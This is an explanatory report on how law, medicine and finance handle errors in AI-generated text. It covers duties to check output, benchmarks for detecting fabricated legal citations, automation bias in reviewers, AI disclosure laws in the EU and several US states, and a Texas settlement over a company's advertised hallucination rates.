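Chatbots are hard to fit into this scheme because a chatbot may write a different answer for each of 10,000 customers, and nobody can approve those answers in advance. But if it gives all of them substantially the same false statement, the effect is that of a mass mailing. FINRA says the classification depends on the nature of the messages and the number of people who receive them, which leaves firms to decide how much to test beforehand and how many conversations to sample. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests logging prompts and answers, recording which model version produced them, and having people check outputs regularly.

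Similarly, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has chosen not to write separate rules for AI and relies on existing ones. Firms' communications must be fair, clear and not misleading, and under the Consumer Duty firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm that gives investment advice through an automated system is as responsible for the suitability of that advice as one that employs human advisers. A senior manager can also be personally accountable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

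These rules bind regulated firms. They do not make the developer of a general chatbot check the savings rates it quotes to the public.

### Who carries the duty

| | Law | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Whoever signs the filing, and usually their firm | The clinician who signs, and often the employer | The firm and its designated supervisors or senior managers |
| What they must check | Every authority in a filing | Each note before signing it | Some messages before use, others by sampling |
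| Is an honest mistake an excuse? | Only after a reasonable inquiry, and perhaps not in Florida | Yes, if a careful clinician could have made it | It may be, if the firm's supervision was reasonable |
| Does the duty bind people who act for themselves? | Yes | No | No |

A personal duty to check gives one person a strong reason to look closely, but it relies on that person's attention every time. A firm-wide duty allows the firm to check a sample of outputs, which can reveal that a tool is unreliable but will miss many individual errors. Hospitals probably need both, because a false drug name can harm one patient, and the doctor who signed the note may never learn that the same AI scribe makes the mistake elsewhere.

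### Can software check citations?

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts, to measure how well AI systems detect false legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half. The other 300 are statements of holdings that models wrote for Dahl and colleagues. The table lists the five types of error and the share of each that GPT-5 caught.

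| Error | Example | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A volume and page that match no case | Over 80% |
| Wrong case name | *Boone v. Vinson* with the volume and page of *Cinel v. Connick* | Over 80% |
| Wrong page within the case | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | "Exclusions" in place of "carve-outs" | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | A holding changed so that its meaning is wrong | 83.2% |

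GPT-5 worked as an agent that could search a case database and the web in up to 30 steps and keep a running record of what it had confirmed. It found 84.4% of the errors in 390 test excerpts (its recall), compared with 58.2% without the search tools.

Its F1 score was much lower, at 55.0%. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of the system's flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

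GPT-5's recall of 84.4% and F1 of 55.0% imply a precision of 40.8%, so about 59% of its flags were false alarms. For every 100 real errors, it would catch 84, miss 16 and raise about 122 false alarms.

An even larger share of the flags would be false in ordinary filings, because about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, far more than in a typical brief. If a document had 100 citations, two of them wrong, and GPT-5 flagged sound material as often as it did in the benchmark, it would raise about 39 false alarms and catch one or two real errors. This estimate is rough because one citation can draw several flags.

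Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code program, flagged fewer citations. It had a precision of 76.1%, a recall of 62.8% and the best F1 score, 68.8%. By the same estimate, it would raise about six false alarms in the 100-citation document but be more likely to miss a real error. A law clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude's shorter list, while a lawyer about to sign a single brief has more reason to accept GPT-5's false alarms.

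Among the errors that checking misses, a misrepresented holding is more serious than a wrong page number, because it can mislead a judge rather than just waste a reader's time. GPT-5 missed about one in six misrepresented holdings. Its result on altered quotations is more encouraging, because Liu and colleagues had replaced only a word or two with synonyms. Weaker models found only around half of the altered quotations and misrepresented holdings.

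Some of the failures look fixable. Liu and colleagues examined the invented cases, wrong names and altered quotations that GPT-5 missed. In 36.7% of these misses, the agent used up its 30 steps before confirming the citation, often after repeating a failed search. Another 30.6% were lapses such as stopping early or returning the answer in the wrong format. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 and may waste fewer steps.

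Checking long briefs is a harder problem. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps for excerpts with a median of two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. They also warn that planted errors may differ from those in real filings. Still, the agent found more than ten citation mistakes that humans had left in the original briefs, so it can be useful as a second check.

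### Using two models to decide what to check

A cheaper approach is to have a person review only the answers on which models disagree. As described earlier, Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed. This halved wrong citations to 9.4% of items but raised unnecessary reviews to 12.7%. The decision model added about 1% to the computing cost.

The extra work for people is larger than the 12.7% suggests, because that figure counts only items where the right holding was available. In the test, 31% of items had no right holding, and a person would also have to review those whenever the system declined to choose. At most 9.4% of all items could have lacked a right holding and still got through with a wrong citation, so at least 22% lacked one and were left for a person. That brings the total to at least 35% of items, compared with about 22% for Gemini alone. A lawyer whose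 questions usually have an answer would have fewer items to review.

The answers that pass are still not safe to file unread. If people review at least 35% of items, the system accepts at most 65%. Wrong citations that it accepts make up 9.4% of all items, so at least one in seven accepted citations is wrong. Demir writes that lawyers must still read what they cite.

The right setting depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. When the two were treated as equally bad, a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination. When a wrong citation was treated as five times as bad, a combination was best for every pair of models that Demir tested. At ten times, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. Nobody has measured the real ratio for legal work, and Demir argues that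 the lawyer or firm should choose it, not the company that sells the tool.

### How well do people check?

All these duties assume that a person who looks at an AI answer will notice its errors, which experiments in medicine give reason to doubt. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, had 20 primary care doctors reply to simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and the doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

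Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, which means giving too much weight to a computer's suggestion. Training does not seem to remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. One group saw correct chatbot advice on six cases, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The bad advice lowered scores, but no group worked without a chatbot, so the trial did not measure how the doctors would have done unaided.

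Experience helps professionals catch wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All groups were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 45%.

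Better AI may make each remaining error harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If checking text works similarly, a reviewer who has read 50 flawless notes will be more likely to miss the mistake in the next one. Patients would still be safer overall, because missing 30% of errors when 1% of notes contain one leaves a mistake in 0.3% of notes, compared with 3.5% when half contain one and reviewers miss 7%.

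There is less experimental evidence about lawyers. Invented cases should be easier to catch than invented symptoms, provided the lawyer checks, because a lawyer can look a case up and get a definite answer, while a doctor checking a note has to compare it with memory. Deciding whether a real case supports an argument takes more judgement, and a confidently worded AI summary could influence a lawyer much as a wrong suggestion influenced the radiologists.

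### Who can look things up

A duty to verify is harder to meet without access to the sources. US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. Liu and colleagues note that the official federal system charges by the page and that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it does not show whether a later court has overruled a case.

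These gaps can make real cases look invented. The LePhantomCite test set includes 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup does not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the others through other searches and left 33 unresolved. A self-represented person who relied on CourtListener alone could make the same mistake and drop a good authority.

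Page numbers are the clearest case of unequal access. For many opinions, only Westlaw and Lexis have the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A better model would not solve this, because the information is behind a paywall.

Canada has gone further towards free access to case law through CanLII, a database funded by its law societies that has nearly all court judgments since 2001. An Ontario tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American judges can't assume checking is that easy, although Florida's rule and the Tenth Circuit's apply to people without a subscription to a legal database.

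UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, which are paid databases, have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same volume and page. Someone who clicks the link and sees a real opinion could conclude that the citation is sound, so they also need to compare the case names. Both services now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations, and Lexis is introducing a system to prevent these mistaken links.

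### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the faster AI produces legal text, the more text a lawyer has to verify by hand, so the net gain may be negligible. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, tells lawyers to assume that any AI system will invent cases and to treat its output like a draft from a clerk on their first day. That means reading every case, checking every quotation and confirming that each case is still good law.

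The argument is strongest for long documents full of obscure citations. Suppose AI saves four hours of drafting and each citation takes ten minutes to check. A brief with 11 citations, about the average in the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, needs just under two hours of checking, so AI still saves time. A brief with 30 citations needs five hours of checking, so the lawyer would have finished sooner without AI.

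That comparison is unfair to AI in one way, however, because a careful lawyer would have read the cited cases anyway. Only the additional reading should be subtracted from the time AI saves. Lawyers lose the whole saving when they have to read many cases they would not otherwise have needed, or search for cited cases that don't exist. Lawyers who were already neglecting their duty to read their authorities will also find that checking takes a lot of extra time.

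Checking can be targeted, which answers Yuvaraj's point. One simple rule is to check an item when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time lost if it is missed, is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes five minutes. If a false citation in a court filing would lead to 20 hours of hearings and corrections, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.4%. Even the best model in the ChatGPT experiment invented 1.23% of its case citations, so a lawyer should check every one. If an error in a rough internal memo would take an hour to fix, the threshold is about 8%, and only the doubtful points need checking.

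Targeting therefore works best where there is a lot of output and a single error does little harm, as in the American Bar Association's contract example. Where everything must be checked, targeting can also help decide what to check first. A doctor short of time could start with the drug names and doses, and with the plan, where most of the negations in GPT-4's notes appeared. A lawyer could start with the citations on which two models disagree, but in California would still have to verify the rest.

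## When must readers be told that AI was used, and do warnings help?

The person who signs a document knows how carefully they checked it, but the reader usually doesn't. Disclosure rules are one response to this problem. A publisher can tell readers that AI wrote a text, that the text may be wrong, or how often that AI system makes errors.

Almost all the laws now in force require only a statement that AI wrote the text. This is the easiest disclosure to enforce, because a regulator can check that a chatbot displays a notice without deciding whether its answers are true. It is also the least useful to a patient deciding whether to trust a dose, because the patient still can't tell whether the system gets one drug name in ten wrong or one in ten thousand.

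### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The broadest rules are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. It divides the duties between providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their professional work. A bank that builds its own customer chatbot can be both.

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) accept a single prominent notice in most cases. A line in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough.

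Under the guidelines, periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for health, legal and financial advice, because users are more likely to be misled. The guidelines also warn of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. Providers have to choose how often to show reminders without much evidence about how many are too many.

Paragraph 1 does not apply if an employee uses AI to help write a reply, since the customer is then dealing with a person. A company therefore does not need to give notice if its staff properly review the chatbot's answers and send them.

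Paragraph 2 requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI output, including text, but a reader normally cannot detect them. Paragraph 3 concerns systems that recognise emotions or sort people by physical features, so it matters little for written advice.

Paragraph 4 covers deepfakes and text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered the text. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

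| Text written or altered by AI | Does paragraph 4 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A newspaper website's summary of an article about a town council decision | Yes |
| A lifestyle article comparing diets for people with a particular disease | Yes |
| A listed company's report with information for investors | Yes |
| A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user | No |
| A consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations | No |

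Most personal advice therefore falls outside paragraph 4, although a chatbot that gives it still needs the notice under paragraph 1.

A text that paragraph 4 covers needs no label if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and, at a minimum, to check the facts. Neither a spell-check nor a review by a second AI system counts. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

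Paragraph 5 requires all these notices to be clear and to appear no later than the first interaction or exposure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the lower amount applies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

All these duties now apply. Providers of systems already on the market had extra time, until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). However, the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Those rules come closest to requiring an error rate, because Article 15 makes providers declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Those instructions would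 go to the hospital using the system, so its patients might never see the figure.

### California, Texas and Utah

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices since January 1, 2025. It requires messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health to include a disclaimer and clear instructions for contacting a person. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about billing and appointments are exempt. The contact instructions are probably more useful to patients than the disclaimer, because a worried patient can act on them.

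Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exception while the bill was under discussion, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). The law does not define "reviewed". A California doctor who read a faulty draft and missed the error, as doctors often did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, could presumably still send it without a disclaimer.

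In Texas, by contrast, review does not replace disclosure. SB 1188, the law on reviewing AI-created records mentioned earlier, also requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*.

A second Texas law, HB 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* explains that health care providers must disclose the use of AI in diagnosis or treatment when they first provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to read it as requiring providers to tell patients that they are interacting with AI. On that reading, a doctor who consults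 an AI tool privately might not have to tell the patient under HB 149, but would still have to under SB 1188 if the tool helped with a diagnosis.

Utah has narrowed its rules on disclosing the use of generative AI. Its original law required everyone in a licensed occupation to disclose it at the start of any consumer interaction, which the law's sponsor came to consider too broad, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), most businesses must disclose it only if a customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals must disclose it at the start of a "high-risk" interaction, which includes personalised financial, legal or medical advice that someone could reasonably rely on for an important decision.

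An accountant in Utah whose chatbot gives tax advice must therefore tell clients at the start that it is AI, while an unlicensed company offering the same chatbot can wait until somebody asks. The company still has a reason to tell people without being asked, because the state cannot take action over a missing disclosure if the chatbot identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation.

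| Rule | Who must disclose | Effect of human review |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Providers of chatbots | No notice if a person reviews and sends the reply |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers who publish AI text on matters of public interest | No label if someone also holds editorial responsibility |
| California, AB 3030 | Health facilities and doctors' offices | No disclaimer if a licensed professional reviews the message |
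| Texas, SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | Practitioners must both review and disclose |
| Utah, SB 226 | Businesses when asked, and licensed professionals in high-risk interactions | No separate exception, but the law covers only AI with little or no human oversight |

None of these rules requires a warning that the text may be wrong, or a figure for how often it is.

### Court orders

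Some judges began to require disclosure after news of the *Mata* filings broke in May 2023. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania made lawyers disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing and certify that they had verified every citation. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench asked only for a statement of how the party had used AI.

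Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, argued against judges' orders requiring lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Existing rules already required lawyers to check their filings. The orders also differed from judge to judge and often defined AI so loosely that they could cover ordinary software. Grossman and colleagues worried that the orders would discourage people from using helpful tools, including people who cannot afford a lawyer. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certification rule in late 2023 and dropped it in June 2024.

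The best argument for disclosure is that it helps opponents and judges decide which filings to check. In *Farris*, a file name that mentioned CoCounsel made the judges suspicious. But disclosure becomes less useful for this purpose as AI use spreads. If a fifth of filings involve AI, opponents can check that fifth first, but if 95% do, disclosure rules out only one filing in 20.

Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the people most likely to misuse AI. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration when a filing contains AI-generated content. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer filed non-existent cases without that declaration and admitted to using an AI tool only after repeated directions from the court. For court filings, a rule that every cited case must exist, like Florida's, seems better than a disclosure rule because an opponent can check compliance by looking up the cases.

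### Journals, legal publishers and newsrooms

Academic publishers mostly require disclosure and checking. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells journals to ask authors at submission whether they used AI. Authors must describe how they used it and take responsibility for the result. They cannot list a chatbot as an author or cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Cambridge University Press, which publishes law books and journals, tells authors to declare AI use and holds them accountable for accuracy.

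Authors rarely comply with journals' rules on disclosing AI use. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), He and Bu found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found explicit disclosures in only 76. Some authors will not have used AI, and some journals exempt light language editing, but these reasons are unlikely to explain a rate as low as 0.1%.

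Authors may keep quiet about using AI partly because disclosure can make readers trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, but an author who thinks discovery is unlikely still has a reason not to disclose it.

Newsrooms put more weight on checking. In its 2023 standards, the Associated Press tells journalists to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as "unvetted source material", like a tip from a stranger. The BBC asks in its guidance for human editorial oversight and openness with the audience about AI. Checking AI output as if it were a tip can catch errors before publication, which a label cannot do.

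### *The Future of Truth*

Disclosure and checking can both take place and still fail, as shown by Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a May 2026 book about how AI affects the idea of truth. Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude for research and said so in the acknowledgements. He says he also marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher.

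Five days after publication, The New York Times asked him about several quotations that looked false or misattributed. He confirmed the next evening that AI had produced them. The technology journalist Kara Swisher rejected a quotation attributed to her, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said another misrepresented her views on emotion. Among the smaller errors, a remark from an interview with Meredith Broussard appeared as a quotation from her book, and a quotation from Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, although McIntyre said it did not distort his views.

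The acknowledgement was accurate, but it could not help a reader tell a real quotation from an invented one. The notes should have helped the fact-checker more, since they identified the risky material. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica suggested that they were not enough because fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied a direct quotation word for word, which is unsafe with AI-assisted research. Rosenbaum described the checking as effective, though "not a hundred percent". Wired, which had published an excerpt, said its editors had verified every quotation in the excerpt.

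A stricter disclosure law would probably have changed little. Rosenbaum said that he did not use AI to write the book, so Article 50(4) might cover only the invented quotations. Even for those, the publisher could argue that a fact-checker and its own editorial responsibility made a label unnecessary. Comparing each quotation with its source would have caught the invented ones. Checking a whole book this way is tedious, but a publisher could limit the work to direct quotations and anything the author's notes trace to AI.

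### Do chatbots still warn patients?

Chatbot companies can add warnings even when no law requires them, and some did so routinely in the early years. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested whether companies still do. The researchers put 500 common medical questions to 17 language models, three times each, and looked for an explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional or cannot give medical advice.

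The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. These averages are a little misleading because the 2022 figure comes from a single model and one Google model accounts for most of the 2024 average of 7.5%. Comparing models from the same company is more reliable.

| Company | Earlier model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022): 26.3% | GPT-4.5: 0% |
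| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024): 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024): 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023): 6% | Grok 3: 0% |

The disclaimer rate fell at all four companies, so the change in the mix of models does not explain the decline. The rate also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong name or dose can do immediate harm.

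Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their other results, because Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which would still be a decline, but a much smaller one.

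Other researchers have found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added one to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Yet in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave none for mammograms.

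Differences in definitions and in the wording of the questions may explain part of this. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which many people would consider a warning and may be more useful than "I am an AI". They also used the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any fixed notice on a chatbot's website, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box about checking important information. Their results are therefore good evidence that disclaimers became rarer in the models' answers, but weaker evidence about everything a patient sees on the screen. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

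### Would more disclaimers help?

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* calls a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard, but acknowledges that nobody knows how well either protects patients from harm.

A generic disclaimer on every chatbot answer doesn't help a patient tell which answers are wrong. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong. If they all have a warning, an answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the chatbot warns on 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 170 have a warning, and 80 of those (47%) are wrong. Of the 830 without a warning, only 20 (2.4%) are wrong, so the patient has a good reason to check the answers with warnings first.

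Real disclaimers do not seem to work this way. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested chatbots on ten invented eye emergencies. Across the cases, DeepSeek R1's rate of disclaimers had almost no linear relationship with its rate of potentially harmful answers. Ten cases is a small sample, but those disclaimers would have done little to help a patient spot dangerous advice.

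Warnings about a specific answer have worked better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. The result supports the earlier proposal to match each hedge to the model's uncertainty, provided that this uncertainty predicts when the model is likely to be wrong.

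### Do AI labels change what readers believe?

A label that only identifies AI as the author can lower trust in accurate text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even if the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers tended to assume that AI had written the whole article, so a label that explains what the AI did might reduce trust less.

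Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found a similar effect for medical advice. They gave 2,280 people identical advice and varied only its stated author. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, and were less willing to follow it. Such caution is useful if the advice is wrong, but patients can also come to harm by ignoring correct advice.

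Disclosure may do little harm when the message comes from a patient's own clinic. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier and colleagues surveyed 1,455 people about sample replies to patients. Disclosing AI authorship lowered satisfaction by roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and over three-quarters of respondents were satisfied whatever the disclosure. A clinic would have trouble using so small a drop to justify hiding its use of AI.

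Lower trust does not always mean less influence. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Most people believed the label, but labeled arguments changed readers' minds as much as unlabeled ones. A label might matter more for a case citation or a drug dose, because readers cannot judge those on their merits as they can an argument.

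These experiments give no good reason to expect an AI label to help readers tell true statements from false ones. People may still have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, and that is reason enough for the chatbot notice in Article 50(1).

### Should human review replace disclosure?

If a label reduces trust, the labeling exceptions for reviewed text in Europe and California give publishers a reason to have a qualified person check it. This benefits readers, because correcting an error helps them more than warning them about one. Suppose 5% of AI drafts contain a serious error and reviewers miss 40% of them, about the rate at which doctors sent faulty drafts unedited in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. Then 2% of reviewed messages contain a serious error, compared with 5% of unreviewed messages with a disclaimer.

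However, a publisher can avoid the label just as easily by merely claiming to have reviewed the text, and readers cannot tell whether it did. A post on the legal blog network LexBlog warns that review under AB 3030 could become a formality and give patients a false sense of security. Research on misinformation makes that worry plausible. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without one. Similarly, if patients learn that AI messages come with a disclaimer, they may put too much trust in a message without one when it has had only a hurried review.

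The EU asks for a little more evidence than California. Around 190 organisations had signed its voluntary code of practice by July 31, 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. The law firm reads the code as requiring documented workflows, so a publisher cannot simply assert that review took place. But signatories outside the media only have to name the person responsible and outline their procedures and staffing, not record the review of each text. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial standards. A regulator could therefore confirm that a publisher has a review process without learning whether anyone used it on a particular article.

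Texas avoids the problem by requiring disclosure even after review, but patients still learn little about how good the review was. Another option is to keep the exception and test the reviewers. A hospital could insert known errors into a small share of drafts, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and record how many its doctors catch. Publishing the result would give patients a measure of how well the checking works, which none of these laws now provides.

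## What may a company claim about its own error rate?

No disclosure law now in force requires companies to advertise an error rate, but some do, and ordinary consumer protection law then applies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. British advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. How much evidence a company needs depends on the rate it claims, and a very low rate requires a great deal.

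### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment in their electronic records. At least four major Texas hospitals sent it patient data in real time, according to the Office of the Texas Attorney General. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

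On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. His office had investigated it under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and alleged that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) calls the agreement the first of its kind but gives no figure for the true error rate.

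The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that the state accepts instead of suing. Under the *Voluntary Compliance* section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a district court must approve it. Signing does not admit a violation, but breaking the promise later counts as initial evidence of one. The two sides asked for approval in late August, and Rangel expected it within weeks. No court ruled on whether the advertised rates were false. Pieces paid no fine, although the Act allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

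Pieces accepted these terms for five years:

- If its marketing mentions a metric for its AI output, it must clearly explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result.
- Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance and keep its marketing consistent with the findings.
- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses, including the product's limits and the risk that inaccurate output poses to patients.
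- It may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or about its testing methods.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected that the agreement concerned only the reporting of hallucination rates and did not mention safety. It also said the industry had no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had spent several years building its own.

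Because there is no common scale, a company can fairly defend itself against the charge that it departed from a standard. But the lack of a scale is also the best argument for the first term, because if every company defines "severe" for itself, a hospital cannot interpret the rate without the definition.

### How many checks a low rate needs

Suppose reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe hallucination. If the true rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

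(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 checked summaries contain no severe error, the true rate is probably no higher than 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A company that claims a rate below *r* therefore needs about 3/*r* checks without a severe error.

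In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%. The company expected to get below one error per million summaries. The table applies the rule of three to those two rates and to the one that Texas challenged.

| Severe hallucination rate | Checks needed, with no severe error |
|---|---|
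| Below 0.1% (announced in 2023) | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 (challenged by Texas) | 300,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million (the 2023 target) | 3 million |

The headline of the 2023 announcement gave the rate as "<.001", with no percent sign, which means less than 0.1%. A reader could easily confuse this with the later claim of 0.001%, which is a hundred times lower.

If a reviewer needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. These checks would support the company's claim only if the reviewer found no severe errors. With one severe error, the company would need about 474,000 checks, and with two, about 630,000.

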